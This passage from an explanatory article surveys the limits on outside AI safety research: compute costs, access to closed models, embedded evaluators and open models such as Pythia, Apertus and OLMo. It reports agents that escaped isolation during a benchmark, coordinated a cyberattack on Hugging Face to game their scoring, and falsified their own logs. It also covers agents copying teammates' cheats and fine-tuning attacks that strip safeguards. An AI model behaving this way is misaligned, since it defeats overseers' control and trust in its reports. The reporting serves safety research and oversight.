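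The study is dated 20 November 2026, so developers have had little time to act on it. Its recommendations are easy to try. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach a team before the system accepts a cheat. In one experiment with unlabelled work, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

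### Investigating a real incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents cheated together during a test in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

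The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible, as in Vaid's experiments, although here the benchmark's designers had not intended the tasks to be impossible. These agents looked for a way to fool the scoring program. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the program to check how they had obtained those answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also tried altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications.

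Wijk and colleagues report that, once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined it. This resembles the spread that Vaid measured, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both the incident and some of Vaid's experiments. But the 90% covers only agents that had already found the board, and many of them were looking for ways to cheat before they encountered other agents there. Vaid could show that seeing a cheat caused more cheating, but nobody compared the agents in the incident with a group given the same tasks and no message board. The investigators could still show how agents behaved in circumstances that no university had thought to create.

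They could do this only with records that OpenAI held. They spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. Two days had seemed enough, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. The extra visits corrected at least one mistake, since they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project until they learned on the last visit that it was an agent's name. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. The analysis used about $400,000 in free API credits, ten times the cost of all the rollouts that the Princeton leaderboard reported.

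OpenAI also defined the dates and questions that the investigation would cover, excluded its own handling of the incident, and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as air accident investigators.

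OpenAI drew on the investigation's findings for a 37-page technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered that report when it and the investigators' own came out on 26 August. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because one of the models was internal to OpenAI and the company allowed the investigators to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. But a university group can still give GPT-5.6 Sol impossible tasks and a shared message board, and test which affects its behavior more, for as long as OpenAI sells access to the model.

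## What access outsiders have to closed and very large models

Access to a model is a separate limit from computing power, and a lack of either can rule out an experiment. Harvard has 384 H100s but can't read Claude's parameters, while a student with one gaming card can read all the parameters of a small Llama model. No university could have bought the records that let outsiders reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, either.

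*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss serious faults. The paper calls anything between black-box and white-box access "grey-box". It also introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, source code, internal test results and other records of how a company made a model and uses it.

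### Five levels of access

One of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only send text and read the replies can ask the same question as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers. This test can prove that the chatbot panders, but not that it never does. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no pandering, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1% in conversations of that kind. The result is little evidence about other kinds of conversation, and a random sample would almost certainly miss a fault that appears only after a particular phrase.

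Black-box access also makes it hard for researchers to tell which part of a system produced a behavior. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that reads the request first. Asking the chatbot for its reasons doesn't reliably show which, because language models often give inaccurate explanations of how they reached a decision.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, gives more credit to black-box testing. It treats such testing as the minimum for any informative audit because it provides evidence about how the system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since a test can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper also identifies a weakness in studying parameters alone, since customers receive the output of a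 whole product, which includes filters and hidden instructions.

The next level adds output probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before one is chosen, and some APIs return the highest ones. Suppose the chatbot agrees with a statement 60% of the time when the user seems liberal and 63% when the user seems conservative. From text alone, the auditor would need about 4,000 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With probabilities, one request per version may be enough. The reduction is smaller for reasoning models, whose answers depend on intermediate steps that vary from run to run. Probabilities also help an attacker, who can change a prompt one word at a time and keep the changes that make a forbidden answer more likely. They don't show why the model gives one answer a higher probability than another.

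Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads examples, the company does the training, and the customer can then question the altered model. An auditor could test how few examples it takes to make a chatbot pander or to stop it from pandering. Casper and colleagues also propose using fine-tuning to look for dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training. Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through such a service. But the company chooses the training method and can reject the data. It also returns only text, so finding the toxic persona feature inside GPT-4o required researchers at OpenAI.

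With the full parameters, the auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the input or the model would affect the result. An attack program can use them to improve a prompt far more efficiently than by guessing. This is harder with text than with images, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including prompts that people write by hand. But the two approaches find different faults, because gradient methods often produce nonsense strings that no person would think to try.

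The auditor could also train a probe to guess the user's politics from the activations. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier can do this, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander than any set of sample answers. This is right in principle, but a probe can also fail because it is too simple or has poor training data. Their paper also cites sparse autoencoders as a recent step towards stronger assurances, but the comparisons at Stanford and MIT have since made them look less promising. Gradient attacks and fine-tuning don't depend on interpreting the model, so they still support the case for white-box access.

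An auditor can't tell from a model's parameters why it came to pander. The people who rated its answers during training may have preferred those that matched their own views, but the auditor could discover this only from the company's records. Auditors can also use records to find faults that nobody was testing for. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public data sets, which turned up child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Fully open models, whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights, give outsiders much of this access, but they are smaller than frontier models.

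### Borrowing a very large model

Researchers can make little use of open weights if they don't have the hardware to load them. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, which is more than the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a machine with eight H100s. Two such machines would have cost about $500,000 in 2024. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models running on shared GPUs. Researchers elsewhere can experiment on these models through NNsight, a free Python library described in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024).

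A researcher first uses a laptop to open an outline of the model that lists the names and shapes of the layers but has none of the parameters. The researcher then writes a short program that specifies which layer to read, what to calculate from its activations and which results to keep. NNsight sends the program and the input text to NDIF's server. The server runs the text through its copy of the model, carries out the instructions at the chosen layer and sends back the results.

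Doing the calculation on the server avoids moving much data. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the activations for a text of 1,000 tokens take up about 16 megabytes per layer, or 1.3 gigabytes for all 80 layers. A researcher who wants to train a simple probe can have the server average them over the tokens first, which leaves 16 kilobytes per layer. Researchers can also steer the model by sending instructions that change its activations partway through. The change applies only to that request, so other people can use the same copy of the model.

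Researchers can use the National Deep Inference Fabric's (NDIF) GPUs for free, but they share them with others and can use only the models that NDIF has chosen to load, which have included Llama 3.1 405B. This suits probing and steering better than full fine-tuning, which would require a private copy of the model and several times as much memory.

Casper and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "de facto white-box" access, because users can run almost any analysis without being able to copy the parameters. They propose it for closed models too, but users might be able to reconstruct the weights from some results, such as a large enough collection of products of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues also propose giving auditors full access to a mock model, on which they develop their tests before the company runs them on the real one. For the most sensitive work, auditors could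 go to the company's offices, as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

### Permission to test closed models

Most outside researchers use closed models as ordinary customers, under terms that typically forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. A researcher who tests a jailbreak to report it therefore breaks the same rule as someone who wants to use it. The company can suspend the researcher's account, which could end a project halfway through, or in principle take legal action.

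*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes that companies commit to not suing researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and to not suspending their accounts. The second commitment is harder to keep because a malicious user can also claim to be doing research. The paper suggests that a trusted third party, such as a university, could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. These commitments would make black-box testing safer for researchers but would not give them deeper access.

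Research access programmes mostly help with cost. OpenAI's, for example, has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, enough for about 540 agent rollouts at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price. Selected evaluators get more access. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

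### When Anthropic weakened answers in secret

A customer also has to trust that the company isn't secretly making the model's answers worse. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, the document in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the original version about requests for help with frontier model development, such as building the software for pre-training or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers worse, and this would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic's methods would include rewriting the prompt, steering the activations and applying small fine-tuned adapters.

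Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the worst offenders to ignore them.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the reaction was hostile, even from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in "an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, was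 more tolerant of the filters for cybersecurity and biology, which were also sensitive and frustrating but told users when they had been triggered.

Anthropic backed down within about a day, and a spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." According to a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic originally hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to get right. A hidden one, according to the statement, can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has described the new version since 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and the user is notified. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen to have another model answer.

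The hidden version was a particular problem for safety research. Evaluators especially want to measure whether a model can speed up AI development, and an outsider testing Fable 5 on this could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for a lack of ability. Repeating the test would not have helped, because the safeguard could have weakened the answer every time. The visible version avoids that mistake as long as researchers check for fallbacks, since a benchmark score that includes them partly measures Opus 4.8.

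After the reversal, the restriction remained but was no longer secret. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed it had the right to make this decision. Anthropic says that the classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. That majority probably includes most of the research a university can afford. Anthropic also acknowledged that false alarms might become more common at first. Outsiders can't easily check how narrow the classifiers are, and the terms they agreed to in June can change with the next model. Ordinary product updates can also disrupt experiments. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool Claude Code in ways that made it perform worse.

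### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few outside organisations work on their premises. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). External evaluators had usually tested the finished model shortly before release, too late to catch the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company runs and monitors its models, which outsiders with only API access can't see.

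Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who also worked on the Casper paper, made a similar point at a briefing in September. He said that companies' published evaluations may not represent the conditions in which they have used their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI had left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

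For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the reports (also noted in Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

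METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

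The House of Commons business committee then asked Anthropic about the removals. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR's main finding is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. This is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the data and could reveal what was missing. But a university researcher who doubts the figure cannot recalculate it.

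OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them or their successors safe. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

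The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but argued that OpenAI had fallen short of a pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, but OpenAI's agreements limit each group to a fixed scope. This limit hinders this kind of work because investigators can't know in advance which records they will want.

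None of the organisations that the two companies have named is a university. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face and others it hasn't named. Anthropic asks for expertise in evaluating frontier models and independence from the company, criteria that don't exclude academics. But academic research usually depends on publishing enough detail for others to repeat the work, and METR could not do that in its report. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also argued that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

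### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers who need access to a model's internals and have no agreement with a company must use open-weight models. The best of these are now mostly Chinese and are some months behind the best closed models. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months on its index of general capability. Such estimates cover only publicly available models, so the lag behind companies' strongest unreleased models is longer.

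The open-weight models that academics can run themselves are further behind. Kimi K2.5, which some of the agents in the Northeastern study used, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, or seven H100s, which is more than most academics can use. A shared service such as NDIF can narrow this gap, but only for the models it loads.

The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in test scores, so methods developed on them may still be useful for current closed models. Some findings have carried over well. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running gradient methods on open models and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. The explanation for emergent misalignment also looked much the same in a small Qwen model and in GPT-4o.

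Failure rates carry over much less reliably. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's accepted cheat, while GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always did, although both are recent closed models. An open-weight model that matches last spring's Claude on benchmarks may also behave quite differently, because its developer trained it on different data and rewarded different behavior. A researcher who finds a fault in an open-weight model can try to reproduce it in a closed one through the API, which is often affordable. If the fault doesn't appear, the researcher usually can't tell whether the closed model lacks it, a filter is blocking it, or the prompt needs changing.

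## Training models in the open with public compute

Researchers can rarely tell from a model's parameters alone which training data produced a behaviour, or when during training the behaviour emerged. To find out, they need control over pre-training, or at least detailed records from someone who had that control.

### Questions that need control over pre-training

OpenAI traces emergent misalignment to villains in the pre-training data, but outsiders can't fully test this explanation on finished models, which have already learned from that data. The Bonn group found stories about villains in training text, but that doesn't prove the stories caused the behaviour. A direct test would be to pre-train two models that differ only in whether their data include such stories, fine-tune both on the same bad advice and compare them.

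Researchers need less compute to find out when a behaviour appears if the developer has published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They can test each copy without training anything. If the developer has also published the training data in the order they were used, researchers can look up what the model was trained on just before the behaviour appeared.

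EleutherAI designed Pythia for this kind of work, and it became the forerunner of today's fully open models. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained every size on the same public text in the same order and released 154 checkpoints of each. If a behaviour appears in the large models but not the small ones, a difference in data can't be the reason.

Checkpoints also let researchers run some experiments on training data with less compute. For the original Pythia study in 2023, Biderman and colleagues went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender stereotyping on standard tests. This method works only for changes late in training, because the model keeps what it learned from the first 93% of the data. To study a model trained on no text about a subject,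 researchers have to train one from scratch.

### A model that never read the dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford asked whether an open-weight model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned dangerous material. They studied a subject in biology that could help someone cause serious harm. Open-weight models are difficult to make safer because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it. Developers normally add safeguards after pre-training, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently remove them.

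They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia. Each trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific writing and more questions with answers. The baseline model trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program first flagged every document that contained at least two of about 6,000 technical terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, or 8.4% of the first stage and 9.4% of the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless, and so removed only 5.0%. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

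To measure the models' dangerous knowledge, the group used a public benchmark of harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for it. The benchmark was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The group therefore gave three other language models the answers without the questions, and discarded the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three still got right. In a separate test, the group calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

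| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Filtered subject, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They stayed above chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because they could still rule out some options without knowing the subject. Filtering had little effect on general ability. The weak filter's average was higher almost entirely because of one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so the higher average is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

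The filters could also have removed documents that resemble exam questions, which would have made the models worse at the format without reducing their knowledge of the subject. To check, the group trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both models' scores on the filtered subject rose by about two percentage points, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

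The group then tried to teach the models the filtered subject by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when the dangerous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

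An attack that takes 34 GPU-hours uses little compute, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get. The benchmark and its accompanying data sets cost more than $200,000 to make, and really dangerous text would require rarer expertise.

Filtering doesn't help if the user supplies the information. When the group put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the baseline did. An agent with web search could therefore recover some of the filtered information, although a person could also find it by searching without a model. Adding circuit breaking made filtered models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

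The result may also not extend from knowledge to behaviour. Two earlier studies removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data of smaller models, and found that this sometimes made the models easier to jailbreak. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked a model from one of these studies, they found it only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. If they are right, leaving villains out of the training data might not prevent emergent misalignment. Testing this would take at least one more pair of training runs.

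The models were also weak for their size, because the group stopped training once the baseline scored 50% on the full benchmark. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related science. The group released 18 models, most with checkpoints, but not the text it had removed. Other researchers can now study the internals of two models that differ only in their training data.

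### Estimating the cost of a training run

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token gives a formula for a whole training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, multiplying by it and adding the result to a running total. Working backwards to find the corrections takes about four more, because the program calculates how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing each token with the earlier ones, which matter more for long texts.

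For one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the formula gives 6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The group measured 3.1 × 10²², which is 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of six. Most of the difference came from recomputing intermediate results to save memory, which adds about two operations per parameter per token.

Each run took about 15,600 hours of H100 time, or five days on 128 GPUs. That would cost about $31,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A university with one machine of eight H100s would need 81 days, somewhat longer than expected from the Brown group's timings for a model of this size. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

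The whole project cost much more than a single run. The group did all its pre-training under a $476,000 computing contract, but the released models account for only about 68,000 GPU-hours, or $136,000 at $2 per hour. The rest may have gone to unreleased experiments, idle machines or a higher hourly price. A university that budgets only for the models it plans to publish could run out of money well before it finishes.

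### Apertus and the scale of a public model

Apertus is among the largest fully open models. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) led the project and released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues report in *Apertus* (2025) that they trained both models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. They also published intermediate checkpoints, evaluation software and scripts that rebuild the training data.

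The formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, for the larger model. The Swiss group's own estimate, which counts the major operations one by one, is 7% higher. The main run took around six million GPU-hours, not counting failures and restarts. At $2 per hour, that would cost $12 million. The group thinks it could repeat the run in 90 days on 4,096 GPUs if everything were set up in advance. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, or almost $18 million.

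Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025, took about 40 times as many GPU-hours to train as Apertus, on GPUs of the same generation. If Grok 4's GPUs ran as fast as those in the *Deep Ignorance* project, they performed about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, almost 80 times as many as for Apertus. This ratio is higher because the GPUs used for Apertus averaged only a little over half that speed. If training costs have kept growing by a factor of 3.5 a year since Grok 4's release, a frontier run in late 2026 would cost more than 200 times as much as Apertus.

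Apertus also took a lot of engineering. Its report lists about 100 people, and the supercomputing centre's staff had to deal with a faulty GPU driver, operating system crashes and storage that was too slow. While training the smaller model, the team tried a less precise number format that made training 26% faster. After 300 billion tokens the model's errors began to increase, and the team had to go back to the old format.

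Safety researchers can use Apertus to study how models memorise private or copyrighted text. The team trained it with the Goldfish objective, which leaves about one token in 50 out of the error calculation. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether it is left out, so a repeated passage always has the same gaps, and a model reciting the passage tends to make a mistake at one of them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. They also published artificial text for research on memorisation and on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds text to the training data to plant a behaviour. Because researchers know what this text contains, they can test whether it affected the model, which they can't do when the training data is secret.

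Access to Apertus 70B's training data doesn't replace a controlled experiment, because there is no second version of the model trained on different text. Training it took enough GPU-hours for about 380 runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers would probably learn more about cause and effect from a few dozen small models with planned differences than from one large model, unless the behaviour they are studying appears only in large models.

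The latest version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it keeps the two sizes and builds on the first version. CSCS (2026) lists image and audio input and better reasoning and tool use among the changes. Swiss academics can use it through an API on the centre's machines, so they don't need their own hardware to run the 70-billion-parameter model.

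Most of the uses of Apertus that its developers describe are unrelated to safety. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with it, and a news outlet in Basel uses it to search parliamentary transcripts. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reports more than four million downloads but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit the model's competitiveness. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is reasonable for a public model, but findings about Apertus may not apply to the most capable systems.

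### OLMo and Marin

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, develops the OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how it trained OLMo 2 on up to six trillion tokens. By the formula, training the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters, took at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the figure for Apertus.

Its successor, Olmo 3, comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes publishing the data, code and checkpoints for every stage, including the later training that turns a text predictor into a reasoning model. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* stresses that fully open models must be competitive, not just replicate models from six to twelve months earlier.

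The records of later training may be the most useful part for safety researchers. The release includes several 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning on different kinds of tasks, such as mathematics, programming or following instructions. A group that wants to know whether rewarding a model for passing programming tests teaches it to cheat can start from known data and compare these models. Olmo gives universities a smaller version of the kind of training that Anthropic used to study this question, and they can modify it.

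Training after pre-training can also take a lot of compute. Data Phoenix reports that Ai2 improved its largest reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, by continuing reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs. That comes to about 113,000 GPU-hours, seven times as many as pre-training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took.

Marin began at Stanford and publishes its work while it is still in progress. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab" that shares its experiments and training logs as well as its data and code, so outsiders can learn from failed attempts, which developers usually leave out. In Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on TPUs, Google's AI chips. One person kept the run going on most days, which was possible partly because the team could build on open software and data.

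Marin's more recent work tests whether small models can be used to predict how a large one will perform. Marin released Delphi, a series inspired by Pythia in which models of different sizes follow the same recipe. Before training the largest, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, the team published a forecast of its final loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used about 1/300 of the compute of the run itself. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* runs, the large model would take about 50,000 H100-hours to train and the forecast would take about 170, or less than two days on four H100s.

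The group also uses the same models to forecast scores on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Observational scaling laws also forecast scores, but from models that differ in data and method as well as size. With Delphi, researchers can be more confident that scale caused a change. Forecasting a dangerous ability would be harder than forecasting loss, since small models may score zero on every test of it.

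In 2026 Marin moved to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any token. The team published a forecast loss of 2.252 before the run, and the actual loss was slightly lower. N in the formula is the number of active parameters for such models, so 10²³ operations correspond to about a trillion tokens. Counting all 129 billion would overestimate the computation eightfold. Many frontier models use this design, and outsiders can now study it more easily. In October 2026, Ai2 also released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models.

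| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, largest | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10²² |
| *Deep Ignorance*, each model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 3.1 × 10²² (measured) |
| Marin Delphi, largest | 25 billion | 600 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Marin mixture of experts | 129 billion (16 billion active) | about 1 trillion | 1 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2, largest | 32 billion | up to 6 trillion | up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
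| Apertus, largest | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |

### Who supplies the computing

Apertus was possible because Switzerland already had Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 suitable GPUs. The supercomputing centre granted the project time on it. At its peak, training used 38% of the GPUs, and the larger model's run lasted several months, which is more computing time than most countries could offer one academic project.

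Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Scientists, public bodies and small companies can use it free of charge, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs of the type that trained Apertus, so it could supply six million GPU-hours in about 46 days if nobody else used it. According to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), the government has committed £1 billion to expanding the programme at least twentyfold by 2030.

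The consultancy London Economics evaluated the programme's first phase for the government, which published the findings in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises them. Researchers at 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects, more than any other group of users. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. About two fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. That figure relies on users' own judgement, and some might have found computing elsewhere without the programme.

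Capacity was sufficient during the evaluation period, but the consultants saw signs that this was changing. The government's venture fund, Sovereign AI, now also offers computing to start-ups. Salmon also reports that another consultancy, Technopolis, forecasts that demand will rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure looks far too high if it refers to Britain alone, because it would require about four million H100s running all year, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

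The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation runs it with other government agencies, and it gives researchers time on public supercomputers and computing that companies donate. Its first call for projects was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the first 35 projects received allocations in May 2024. Like the British programme, it serves researchers in many fields, so safety projects compete with work on medicine or climate for the same machines.

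The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, runs a cluster only for safety research. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster* documentation lists ten machines with eight A100s each, or 80 GPUs. An older page still lists 256, so the cluster seems to have shrunk. At the efficiency of the *Deep Ignorance* runs, training one *Deep Ignorance* model on all 80 GPUs would take 26 days, and training Apertus 70B would take about 15 years.

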